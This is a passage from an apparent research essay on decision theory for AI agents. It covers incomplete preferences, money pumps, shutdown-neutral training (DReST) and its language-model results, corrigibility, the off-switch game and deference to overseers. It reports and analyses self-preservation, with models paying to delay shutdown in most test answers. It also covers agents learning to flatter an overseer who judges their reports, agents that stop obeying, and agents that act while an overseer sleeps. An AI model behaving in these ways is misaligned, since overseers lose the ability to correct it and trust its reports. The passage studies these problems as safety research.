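Suppose the agent thinks only that the chance of heads is between 10% and 80%. On average, the first bet gains $12.50 if the chance is 10% and loses $5 if it is 80%, while the second loses $7.50 at 10% and gains $10 at 80%. The agent therefore has no preference between taking and leaving either bet, and it may refuse both. An agent with a single probability would take at least one, because the first bet is favourable whenever the chance of heads is below 60% and the second whenever it is above 40%. No bookie can make a Dutch book against the agent with the range of probabilities, but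 that agent may pass up a sure gain.

### Rules that stop the pump

In the 1980s, long before anyone raised this problem about AI, the economist Truman Bewley proposed that an agent with incomplete preferences keeps what it has unless it prefers the alternative, a behavior he called inertia. Inertia stops the pump at the first offer, because the agent doesn't prefer B to A. Michael Mandler argued in 2005 that agents who keep the status quo can make choices that look inconsistent without trading down to something worse than they started with. But an agent that applies inertia to each offer separately will turn down both of Elga's bets.

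Thornley suggested a less cautious rule in his 2023 post on coherence theorems: never choose an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. The agent may swap A for B, but it then refuses to swap B for A−, because A− is worse than A, which it has already turned down. The rule also stops an agent from refusing both of Elga's bets, if combinations of bets count as options. An agent that refuses the first bet has turned down the chance to take both and gain a sure $5. Refusing the second bet would leave it with nothing, which is worse, so it has to take the second bet.

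Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives a rule for agents that know which decisions they may face. Roughly, the agent compares whole plans, discards any plan that leads to something worse than another plan would, and picks freely among the rest. It may later switch only to a plan that was acceptable from the start. In the pump, the agent discards the plan of making both trades because it leads to A−, while refusing everything leads to A. It also discards the plan of refusing both of Elga's bets, because another plan leads to something better.

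Gustafsson would object that only the options still open should affect a choice. Under Thornley's rule, an agent that holds B refuses A− if it once turned down A, but may accept A− if it never had the chance to take A. That may be irrational, but whether the agent can follow the rule matters more to its designer, and nothing prevents the agent from doing so.

### Memory and foresight

Thornley's rule works only if the agent remembers enough of its past offers. If it remembers only the last ten, a trader can exploit it by making ten irrelevant offers between the two that matter. The agent can save space by forgetting any option that is worse than another it remembers. But the list of remembered options can still grow very long when offers combine, as Elga's bets do, because 30 yes-or-no offers allow more than a billion combinations.

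Memory doesn't help once the good options are gone. Suppose the agent swaps A for B, the medical school closes, and the only place left is at the music school without the grant. The rule forbids taking that place, but the agent has no other option. An agent that had foreseen the closure would have kept A. A fully coherent agent that failed to foresee it could lose in the same way, so the loss isn't caused by gaps in the agent's preferences.

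Petersen's rule needs foresight from the start, and the number of plans to compare at least doubles with each yes-or-no offer.

The agent can use much less memory by picking one way of filling the gaps and sticking to it until the series of offers ends. With Elga's bets, it could pick any probability in its range and would have to remember only that number. At 45% it takes both bets, and at 30% it takes only the first. Whichever probability it picks, it never refuses both. But while the series lasts, the agent behaves as if it had no gaps.

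### Would the agent contract its gaps away?

John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that agents with gaps in their preferences have a reason to fill them permanently. They treat such an agent as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. Suppose one member cares only about apples and the other only about pears. A coin toss will decide whether a trader offers ten apples for a pear or ten pears for an apple. One member will veto whichever offer comes, so the committee gets nothing. Before the toss, however, both members would benefit from signing a contract to accept either offer. Each would then have an even chance of gaining ten of the fruit it cares about or losing one, for an average gain of 4.5.

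After signing, the agent will give up a pear for ten apples, which it would not have done before. Enough contracts of this kind fix a rate of exchange between apples and pears, and the agent then has complete preferences. The agent fills the gaps for its own benefit, without needing to be exploited by a trader.

The argument depends on every member expecting to gain. If the trader only offers apples for pears, the member that cares about pears will not sign, and the gap remains. The members must also roughly agree on how likely each offer is and have some way to enforce the contract after the toss.

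An agent that follows Petersen's rule can collect the same gain without a contract, because accepting either offer is a better plan for both members than accepting neither. This settles only what it does about these offers, and its preferences about other fruit stay as incomplete as before. This reply weakens as the plan gets longer. If the agent can randomise, any plan that no other plan beats is also the best plan under some fixed weighting of apples and pears. An agent that planned its whole life at once would therefore act as if its preferences were complete. An agent that plans a day at a time can use a different weighting tomorrow, which helps to keep its preferences incomplete, but it will miss deals that bring a gain only across several days.

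An agent that fills the gaps in its preferences could also serve the person it works for badly. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that someone who must choose between options she cannot compare will look irrational to a robot that learns from her choices, since she may choose differently next time. A robot that settled on a rate of exchange between the options would be acting on a preference she doesn't have.

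### Several utility functions at once

The bounded standards in the earlier sections assume a single reward number, which ranks every pair of options and so leaves no gaps. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that the usual alternative doesn't recognise gaps either. Designers with several objectives often list the options that no other option beats on every objective. Three apples and four oranges may be on this list together with one apple and seven oranges, whether the agent finds the two bundles equally good or cannot rank them. To tell which, one has to improve one bundle slightly and see whether the agent now prefers it, as it would if the two had been equally good.

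A set of utility functions can represent gaps in an agent's preferences. The agent prefers one option to another only if every function in the set gives it a higher value. If the functions disagree, the agent has no preference. A natural version of the bounded standard for such an agent is that no adversary from some limited class can drive it to an outcome that is worse on every function.

An agent can meet this demand by choosing weights for the functions once and then using Hedge, or another single-number method, on the weighted total. If the total is at least as high as it would have been had the agent refused every offer, then at least one function is too. But a fixed weighting ranks every pair of options, so the agent's preferences no longer have gaps.

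In 1956 the statistician David Blackwell found a method that doesn't need fixed weights. He studied repeated games in which the payoff of each round is a list of numbers instead of one, and asked when a player can steer the average of these lists into a chosen target, whatever the opponent does. He called such a target approachable. A convex target, meaning one that contains every point between any two of its points, is approachable exactly when the player has, for every mixture of moves the opponent might use, a reply whose expected payoff lies in the target.

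A trading agent can aim to do at least as well on average, by each of its utility functions, as if it had refused every offer. It keeps a running total of the changes in each function, starting at zero and counting a refusal as zero. A function's shortfall is the amount by which its total is below zero, or zero if the total isn't negative. When an offer arrives, the agent multiplies the change it would make in each function by that function's shortfall and adds up the results. It may accept the offer only if the sum is not negative.

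Suppose there are two functions, and a trader has two offers. One changes the totals by −3 and +1, the other by +1 and −3. The agent starts with no shortfall, so it may accept the first offer, which takes the totals to −3 and 1. The sum for the second offer is then 3 × 1 + 0 × (−3) = 3, so the agent may accept that too, which takes the totals to −2 and −2. The trader has pumped the agent, which is now worse off on both functions. But each shortfall is now 2, so the sum for either offer is −4, and the agent refuses both from then on.

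The proof that this works in general takes one line. Let $d_t$ be the list of shortfalls after t offers, $r_{t+1}$ the changes from the next offer, and G the largest size that an offer can have, where the size of a list is the square root of the sum of its squares. If the agent accepts, then

$$\|d_{t+1}\|^2 \le \|d_t\|^2 - 2\,d_t \cdot r_{t+1} + \|r_{t+1}\|^2 \le \|d_t\|^2 + G^2$$

The middle term is twice the sum that the agent checked, which was not negative, so it cannot increase the shortfalls. After T offers, the size of the shortfalls is therefore at most G√T. In the example, G is about 3.2, so over 10,000 offers the agent can lose at most about 316 on either function, an average of 0.03 per offer.

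The proven bound holds even against a trader with unlimited computing power. The agent needs to remember only one number per function and needs no foresight. But a money pump may work on it a few times, which the rules of Thornley and Petersen don't allow. The proof also assumes that gains and losses add up across trades and that the agent can always refuse. It doesn't cover missed gains such as Elga's $5.

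The stronger standards plausibly extend to sets of utility functions in the same way, but this has not been proved. For example, a version of logical induction might judge a trader by its profits on every utility function in the set. Bounded inductive agents are harder to adapt because their auction has to find the highest bid, and there may not be one when each hypothesis promises a list of rewards.

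### Gaps between short and long runs

Thornley proposes AI agents that have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything an agent does and encounters until it shuts down. Such an agent might prefer a short trajectory that earns 9 points to one that earns 8, and a long trajectory that earns 7 to one that earns 6. But it would have no preference between any short trajectory and any long one, however large the difference in points. Other designs for agents that accept shutdown don't need gaps in the agent's preferences. Benavoli and colleagues, for example, would give the shutdown instruction absolute priority over every other task.

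"Preference" is defined here by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and has no preference if it would choose at random. This raises the worry that the agent would also resist shutdown at random. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) reply that an agent in the real world never chooses between runs whose lengths are certain. All its options leave some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one, and they expect the agent to be unwilling to give up anything to change those chances. An agent that did so would be like someone who lets a coin decide between two options and then spends money to bias the coin.

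Thornley has a proof that this unwillingness, which he calls neutrality, follows from the gaps together with some further conditions. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, give a stronger version of the result. Each option X gets a total,

$$S(X) = \sum_{l} U_l(X)$$

where $U_l(X)$ is the expected utility of X if the run turns out to have length l, and the sum covers every length that X could lead to. Between two options with the same possible lengths, the agent always chooses the one with the larger total. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear.

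For example, suppose an agent writing a legal summary has a 65% chance of being shut down early. It will score 3 points if shutdown comes early and 9 if it comes late. It could spend time on a script that cuts the chance of early shutdown to 25%, but it would then score 1 or 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so an ordinary maximiser would write it. A neutral agent would not, because the script lowers the score in both cases. If utility equals points, the utilities for early and late shutdown sum to 12 without the script and 8 with it.

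The stronger condition makes a money pump hard to construct. An agent that meets it ranks all options with the same possible lengths by a single number, and in practice nearly every option has some chance of ending at nearly any time. The gaps matter when the lengths are certain. A trader could then offer the agent a long run worth 7 points in exchange for a short run worth 9, then a short run worth 8 in exchange for the long run.

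Wentworth and Lorell's argument may not apply to these gaps either. Suppose the committee has one member for each possible length, and each member cares only about what the score would be if the run had that length. No member gains from a change in the probabilities of the lengths, so the members have no reason to sign a contract that delays shutdown. They might still agree to trade points at one length for points at another, which would do no harm. But a member that cared about the overall expected score would want to delay shutdown, and it is an open question which committee a trained model resembles.

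### Training models to choose at random

Ordinary training would teach an agent to pick the longer run whenever that earns more. Thornley and colleagues change the reward. The agent goes through the same situation many times in a row, and its reward for collecting a coin of value c in run number i is

$$\lambda^{\,a - \frac{i-1}{k}} \cdot \frac{c}{m}$$

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length as this one, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of this length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, the reward in the second run is multiplied by about 0.95 if the agent repeats the first run's length and by about 1.05 if it switches. An agent that chose the same length 32 times would get a fifth of the normal reward in the last run.

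The agent cannot see or remember its earlier choices, so it cannot alternate between lengths. Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy chooses each length with equal probability and then collects as much as possible. They call the method DReST, for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories".

Their first agents moved around small grids, collecting coins. In one grid, a run lasted four steps, or eight if the agent stepped on a button that delayed shutdown. Agents trained with an ordinary reward learned to press the button almost every time. DReST agents pressed it about half the time, collected the best coin within reach in either case, and took about as long to train. In another grid, the researchers varied the value of one coin and didn't divide the reward by m. The agents' choices stayed fairly random even when one coin was worth ten times the other, and they chose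 neither length more than about 89% of the time. But each agent was trained and tested in the same grid, so the results don't show that agents would behave this way in new situations.

Cullen and colleagues tested this with neural-network agents on 200 grids the agents had never seen. They measured neutrality on a scale from 0, for an agent that always picks the same length, to 1, for an even split between two. DReST agents scored about 0.75 and agents with the ordinary reward scored 0. The DReST agents also collected 74% of the coin value available for the length they had chosen, compared with 64% to 67% for the ordinary agents. Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choices kept the DReST agents from memorising the training grids.

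The first results with a language model, Llama-3.2-3B, looked even better. Its neutrality was 0.97, and in 100 test questions it chose to influence a human overseer 47% of the time, compared with 91% after ordinary training. But on 7 October 2026 the researchers added a correction to their online summary, *Towards shutdownable agents*, explaining that the order of the answer options had partly caused some of the earlier language-model results. They therefore repeated the experiments with four larger models, random option order and brief reasoning before each answer.

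The new training set has 2,048 questions in which a model chooses when it will shut down and how good its work will be. On 500 new questions of this type, neutrality was 0.65 to 0.88 after DReST training and at most 0.06 after ordinary training. Because neutrality was estimated from eight answers per question, even a model equally likely to choose each shutdown time would score only about 0.90. The models almost always picked the better piece of work for the shutdown time they had chosen.

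The harder test used questions like the one about the legal summary, where a model can pay to make a late shutdown more likely, a choice that none of the training questions offered. In another version, paying raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points. The table gives the percentage of answers in which a model paid.

| Model | Main test: ordinary training | Main test: DReST | Small gain: ordinary training | Small gain: DReST |
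|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87 | 68 | 71 | 45 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98 | 93 | 91 | 73 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86 | 66 | 76 | 48 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94 | 75 | 93 | 71 |

In every case, DReST lowered the share of answers that gave something up to delay shutdown, but on the main test that share was still 66% to 93%. A model can evidently learn to choose at random between lengths that are certain without becoming neutral when the lengths are uncertain. Thornley's proof therefore does not yet apply to these models, which presumably violate one of its other conditions or meet the gap condition only roughly.

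Part of the drop could also come from the models answering more randomly, which would move them towards 50%. There is some evidence against this. DReST took two of the models slightly below 50% on the small-gain test, which added randomness alone would not do. The models also still chose sensibly on control questions, influencing shutdown in only 3% to 8% of answers when doing so lowered both the score at each length and the expected score. The evidence is weaker for Gemma and gpt-oss-20b, which stayed well above 50% on both tests.

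All these tests involve single decisions, so it is unknown whether the models would resist a series of trades. DReST also removes, by design, the memory that Thornley's rule against money pumps requires. Developers could restore a deployed agent's memory, but the agent would also have to learn to use it to follow the rule.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that the gaps are needed. Thornley motivates them with a theorem that, under certain assumptions, an agent that can influence whether someone presses a shutdown button will try to prevent it if the agent prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed. Thorstad objects that the theorem ignores the effect of a person asking the agent to stop. The request is evidence that carrying on may be dangerous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will also count disobedience against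 carrying on. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when told to.

This works for an agent that cares about human wishes at least a little. Thornley and his co-authors intend the gaps as a safeguard in case an agent learns the wrong goals, and such an agent might not care about human wishes at all. Thorstad accepts that training may not produce an agent that always does what we want. But he thinks it is a much stronger claim that training may produce an agent that would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe, and that nobody has yet defended this claim properly. The value of the gaps depends largely on how likely training is to produce an agent that would ignore such a warning.

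He also objects that neutral agents perform worse. He compares them to a taxpayer who reasons that he will either go to jail for not paying or he won't, that either way he would be richer if he didn't pay, and that he therefore shouldn't pay. This reasoning ignores how paying affects the chance of jail. A neutral agent similarly ignores how its actions affect how long it runs. If a short run yields one coin and a long run ten, an agent that picks a length at random collects 5.5 on average instead of 10, and the loss grows without limit as the long run's payoff increases.

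Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness omits this loss, because it compares an agent only with what was possible in a run of the length it chose. The loss matters less if people decide how long the agent runs, since a neutral agent makes full use of whatever time it gets. It matters more when only the agent can tell that another hour would be worthwhile. In the legal example, the neutral agent loses 0.4 points out of 5.5.

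Neutrality also lets someone else make early shutdown more likely by offering the agent a small benefit. Suppose a competitor offers the agent 0.1 extra points in both cases, so that it scores 3.1 or 9.1, if it raises the chance of early shutdown from 65% to 95%. The agent accepts because its score improves at each length, although its expected score falls from 5.1 to 3.4. This isn't a loss by the agent's own preferences, and no money pump is involved, but the owner, who wanted good legal summaries, now gets mostly poor ones.

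## Deference: would such an agent keep accepting correction?

Overseers want an agent to do more than accept shutdown. Thorstad reports that Nate Soares and colleagues set out a broader standard, corrigibility, in 2015. A corrigible agent lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves their ability to correct it as it develops. Gaps in an agent's preferences between short and long runs may help it accept shutdown, but they give it no reason to drop a plan when someone tells it to. Dropping the plan requires deference, and the weaker standards of rationality do not by themselves favour an agent that always defers.

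### The overseer as one adviser among many

Suppose an agent answers yes-or-no questions. For each question it has its own estimate and an instruction from an overseer, and it later learns the right answer. The overseer is right 90% of the time and the agent 95%. Over 1,000 questions, always obeying leads to about 100 errors, while following its own estimate leads to about 50. The regret of always obeying is therefore about 50 errors after 1,000 questions and 50,000 after a million. Average regret stays at about 0.05 errors per question instead of approaching zero, so an agent that always obeys is not a no-regret learner.

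A learner that runs Hedge on the two rules "obey" and "use my own estimate" gradually stops obeying. It starts with an even chance of following either rule. With the learning rate set for 10,000 questions, it chooses "obey" about 24% of the time after 1,000 questions and about 3% after 3,000.

The overseer's instructions are still informative, and a learner with a longer list of rules can use them. If the agent and the overseer err independently, they disagree on about 140 questions in every 1,000. The agent is right on 95 of these and the overseer on 45. Suppose that 40 of the disagreements are about law, and the overseer is right on 30 of those. An agent that obeys only on legal questions makes 30 errors per 1,000, fewer than it would make by always obeying or never obeying. A no-regret learner with this rule on its list will keep deferring on legal questions for as long as the overseer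 does better on them. But such an agent treats instructions as advice, and will ignore them wherever the overseer's record is worse than its own.

The record also depends on how the agent keeps score, and the score may be wrong. If a customer-service agent earns a point for every complaint it closes, it will count an overseer as wrong every time she tells it to reopen one that was badly handled. The agent will then stop listening to her on the questions where it most needs correction.

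### The off-switch game

An agent that knows its score may be wrong has a better reason to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that wants whatever a human wants but is unsure what that is. When considering an action, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

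Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 20% chance it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows the value and always chooses correctly, waiting is worth 8, because she blocks the action whenever it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a human, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

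Waiting is better only because the human's choice carries information. If the off switch worked at random, the expected value of waiting would lie between those of acting and switching off, so waiting could never be better than both.

The human may also make mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, waiting is worth 6.8 in the example, which is still more than 4. But the benefit shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. At 95% confidence that the action is good, acting is worth 8.5 and waiting 8.45, so the robot acts without asking. For a robot whose beliefs about the action's value U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

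$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human's choice depends strongly on what the action is worth. The second is the expected value her overrides would lose if they came at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler has poor judgement, so the car should not offer an off switch.

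*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the trade-off designers face. A robot that is too certain has less reason to let an irrational human switch it off, but one that is too uncertain keeps asking and is of little use, so making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the loss of value grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

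Benavoli and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a robot that learns a human's preferences from her choices. When her rationality is limited, the robot will stay under her supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about those preferences. Many machine-learning systems instead produce a single best guess.

### After the agent has learned what it can

The off-switch game lasts one round, and the human is the robot's only source of information. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) leaves open the case of repeated interaction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. In the example, suppose a test would reveal whether the action is good but reduce the payoff by 0.5. Running the test and then deciding is worth 7.5, while asking a human who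 errs 10% of the time is worth 6.8.

Yudkowsky calls the general difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that is unsure of its goal has a reason to learn from its overseer. But once it has learned everything it can from her, its remaining uncertainty gives it no reason to obey, because it can do whatever is best on average across the goals it still considers possible. If the true goal was never among those possibilities, the agent may become confident and wrong, and it will attribute her objections to human error.

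Thorstad's argument that a request to stop is evidence of danger has the same limit. The request gives the agent a reason to stop only while the agent believes that the person may know something it doesn't.

That belief could last a long time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a robot that knows exactly what a human wants may lack some crucial fact about the world that she knows. People's wishes also change, and they usually find out first. So a capable agent might still defer to its owner about dinner long after it had stopped deferring about medicine. How much it defers depends on how much people still know that it can't learn more easily in another way.

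### Letting the overseer define the loss

A designer can instead define loss by the overseer's verdict, so that an answer counts as an error only if she disagrees with it. Always obeying her then produces no errors, while the agent's own estimates produce about 140 in every 1,000, so a no-regret learner learns to obey.

People who rely on the answers then get about 50 more real errors per 1,000 than if the agent used its own judgement. This may be acceptable when the agent's 95% record is in doubt.

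The agent also gains by influencing the verdict. Suppose the overseer approves 80% of accurate reports and 95% of flattering ones. Always writing accurate reports then has a regret of 150 approvals per 1,000 reports, so the agent will learn to flatter her. Under the usual definitions of regret, it gains nothing from slower forms of influence, such as spending a month making her more lenient. An agent that plans ahead or minimises policy regret would count that benefit, so the short-sightedness that loses a bounded inductive agent money is an advantage here.

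### Making obedience a constraint

Another approach keeps the same measure of loss but restricts the rules the learner can choose from. If every rule on its list obeys the overseer, its regret is measured only against obedient rules, and Hedge's bound still holds. When the overseer orders a stop, every rule stops, so the learner has no regret in that round. The 50 extra errors still occur, but they don't count toward its regret.

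A bounded inductive agent needs a restriction of this kind even if obeying is always best. Suppose the agent expects a reward of 0.9 from obeying, and one hypothesis always recommends ignoring the overseer and promises a reward of 1. The agent has to keep testing this hypothesis, and it disobeys each time it does. It can meet the criterion without ever disobeying only if disobedience is not among its options.

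Benavoli and colleagues build the constraint into the agent's preferences. They argue that the value of shutting down must depend on what the overseer has asked for. Otherwise, the agent will resist shutdown or seek it, whatever she says. The value of complying must also be infinitely larger than the value of the task. If disobedience lost the agent only 100 points, it would still disobey to finish a task worth 150. When compliance has absolute priority, no task reward can outweigh it.

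Such preferences violate the continuity axiom, and this can make an agent useless. If the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that it has overlooked an order to stop, it will value reducing that chance more than any amount of work, so it may never stop checking its messages.

The designer can avoid this by giving priority only to orders that the agent has received. But then an agent that dislikes being interrupted can gain by not receiving them, for example by doing its riskier work while the overseer is asleep. To prevent that, the constraint must also forbid the agent to interfere with the overseer or the channel through which she gives orders. Interference is much harder to define than obeying an order to stop.

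### Asking for help

Obedience is most valuable where a mistake can't be undone. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) proves that an agent can learn in a world with such mistakes, which she calls traps, if it can sometimes hand a decision to an adviser. The adviser must be "sane", meaning that it never takes an action that destroys value in the long run and that in every situation it has at least some small probability of taking the best long-run action.

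The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the adviser behaves. It then does the following:

1. It draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a fixed number of rounds.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe, because a sane adviser never walks into a trap.
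3. If the hypotheses disagree, it lets the adviser choose and learns from the choice.
4. It drops any hypothesis that becomes too improbable.

Kosoy measures the agent's planning horizon by how little it discounts the future. Total regret grows as the 3/4 power of the horizon, and the number of delegated decisions grows as the 1/4 power. Ignoring constants, a horizon of 100 million rounds gives a regret of 1% of the maximum and about 100 delegated decisions. But with 10 hypotheses, two actions and an adviser who takes the best action at least 10% of the time, the constants raise the regret bound to at least 72% of the maximum, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is set to 1.

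Plaut and colleagues study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do, never sees its own rewards, and aims to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor would. They don't require a finite list of hypotheses or situations. They first show that no agent can achieve this aim in general unless it keeps asking at a constant rate. Suppose each situation is a point on a line divided into 10,000 sections, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent find the safe action in another. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million rounds must guess in at least 9,000 sections. It will be wrong in about 450,000 rounds, and in their construction each wrong action can carry an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

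The agent can do much better under two assumptions. One is that the mentor's way of choosing belongs to a known class simple enough to learn by ordinary methods. The other, called local generalisation, is that what the mentor would do in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should usually work for a 3.1 mm spot. Plaut and colleagues' agent predicts the mentor's choice with a version of Hedge. It acts on the prediction only if the mentor has already chosen that action in a similar enough situation, and otherwise it asks and does as the mentor says. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions. Hedge limits the number of wrong actions, and the similarity check limits the harm from each.

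In a later paper, Plaut and colleagues extend this to agents that must also earn rewards. They compare the agent's rewards with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an irreversible mistake counts as regret. If the agent's total excess risk over T rounds is at most R, its total reward falls short of the mentor's by at most (T + 1)R. With 10,000 rounds and R = 0.01, the shortfall is at most about 100.

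Both the regret and the number of requests grow at most roughly as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

where n is the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constants, an agent facing a million rounds asks about 32,000 times if there is one feature, but about 530,000 times if there are ten. Plaut and colleagues also concede that the agent has to measure similarity perfectly, which nobody knows how to do in general.

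In both Kosoy's theory and that of Plaut and colleagues, the agent is designed to learn to manage on its own, so it asks for help less often over time. It will keep asking if it keeps meeting unfamiliar situations, and it will do as it is told when it asks. But the agent decides when to ask, and neither theory gives the overseer a way to interrupt an agent that thinks it knows what it is doing. Learning with help can therefore keep an agent from disaster while it learns, but it doesn't make the agent permanently willing to accept correction.

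The theories differ in how far the agent may outperform its adviser. Kosoy's agent can do much better than an adviser who is merely safe. It has to, because an adviser who picks actions at random counts as sane where nothing is dangerous, so always delegating could leave the agent with high regret. Plaut and colleagues' agent tries only to match its mentor. It never sees its rewards, so it can't discover that it could do better, and it will copy the mentor's errors, including the 50 extra per 1,000 in the earlier example.

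### Trust in one's own later beliefs

A logical inductor's trust in its own later probabilities looks like a model of deference. Garrabrant and colleagues proved a theorem about this trust that does more than rule out predictable changes of belief. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, illustrates the difference with a reasoner that gives a sentence 50% today and is sure that its later self will give the sentence 0% if it is true and 100% if it is false. The reasoner expects no change on average, but it doesn't trust its later self.

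The self-trust theorem excludes such cases. Let φ be a sentence, n today, f(n) a later day and p a threshold such as 70%. Then, as n grows,

$$\mathbb{E}_n\big(\mathbb{1}(\phi) \cdot \text{Ind}(\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\phi) > p)\big) \gtrsim p \cdot \mathbb{E}_n\big(\text{Ind}(\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\phi) > p)\big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}_n$ is today's expectation, $\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\phi)$ is the later price of φ, $\mathbb{1}(\phi)$ is 1 if φ is true and 0 if not, and Ind is 1 if the later price is above p and 0 if not. In words, if the inductor supposes that it will later give φ more than 70%, it should give φ at least 70% now.

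A trader would profit if this failed. Suppose the inductor charges 40 cents for a share in "my later price for φ will be above 70 cents", and 25 cents for a share in "that will happen, and φ is true". The trader buys one share of the second sentence for 25 cents and sells 0.7 of a share of the first for 28 cents, which leaves 3 cents. If the later price is not above 70 cents, both sentences are false and the trader keeps the 3 cents. If it is above 70 cents, the trader owes 70 cents but can sell the share of the second sentence for more than that. To prevent this, the inductor has to charge at least 28 cents for the second sentence.

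Ind rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the later price moves just above the threshold. With a sharp cutoff, the theorem would fail for the sentence "my later price for this sentence will be below 70 cents", because anyone who learned that the later price was above 70 cents would know that the sentence was false.

The theorem doesn't carry over to an overseer, because the trader's profit depends on selling at the inductor's own later price. If an overseer says that a sentence is 90% likely, the trader can't sell her a share at 90 cents, so the inductor doesn't have to agree with her. It will treat her statements as evidence. If only 60% of the sentences she rates at 90% turn out true, and it gets feedback soon enough, it will learn to treat her 90% as 60%. Hardy's trust in Ramanujan depended on checking his earlier formulas. An inductor may learn to rely on an overseer in the same way, but only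 as far as her record supports it and only until it can do better itself.

The theorem is also about beliefs, so it does not directly cover an order to stop. The inductor trusts a later self that has had more time to think, but the overseer may not have had more time. An agent that expects to become a better judge than its overseer could use self-trust as a reason to overrule her. Self-trust could therefore contribute to the problem of fully updated deference at least as easily as it could help solve it.

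### Orders from an impostor

An agent that does what it is told is easy to exploit. Suppose a shopping agent obeys any message that seems to come from its owner. A seller could pose as the owner, tell it to pay $100 for an item worth $60, and repeat this until the money runs out. The owner might also send this order herself, perhaps to support a struggling shop. By the agent's own estimate, it loses $40 either way.

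The formal standards treat the two cases differently:

| Standard | Owner's costly order | Impostor's order |
|---|---|---|
| Regret measured by outcomes | Loss | Loss |
| Regret measured by the owner's verdict | No loss | Loss, once she finds out |
| Regret over permitted options | No loss | No loss, unless the constraint excludes forged orders |
| Money pump | No loss, if the agent prefers to obey her | Loss, but caused by a false belief |
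| Logical induction | Not covered | Not covered |

Regret measured by outcomes can't distinguish the owner's orders from an impostor's because it counts only money. A learner that follows this standard will protect itself from the impostor by ignoring the owner too. If the agent wants to do what its owner asks, her order isn't a money pump even when obeying it loses money, just as a return flight to Paris isn't one for someone who wanted the trip. The impostor does leave the agent worse off by its own preferences, but could do the same to a fully coherent agent that believed the message. Logical induction covers only bets on sentences, not orders.

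Deferring to a genuine overseer therefore counts as exploitable only under a standard that ignores the agent's purpose. But an agent that defers to anyone claiming to be its overseer is exploitable in the ordinary sense, so it needs a way to check who is giving the order.

If the adversary has limited computing power, the owner can guard against forged orders by signing her messages with a secret key. Most cryptographers believe that nobody without the key can forge a good digital signature in a reasonable time. If an agent measures regret by its owner's verdict and its list of rules includes "obey only signed messages", it can learn to reject forgeries while still following her orders that leave it worse off. Signatures don't help if someone steals the key or tricks the owner into signing a bad order.

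## What tests of language-model agents show

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now shop, negotiate and make forecasts for people. Researchers cannot directly test whether these models meet some of the standards above. Logical induction and bounded inductive rationality apply only to the long run, so any finite record is compatible with both meeting and failing them. But researchers can measure a model's regret over a few hundred rounds, the profit a bettor could make from its forecasts, how often its preferences form cycles, and how much money it loses when it trades.

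### Regret in repeated choices

The most direct test of regret is *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024), though its models are now several generations old. It tested mainly GPT-4 and GPT-4o, along with GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B. In the basic test, a model chose between two actions in every round. The prompt listed the loss from both actions in each earlier round and asked for the probability of taking each one next, without telling the model to minimise regret.

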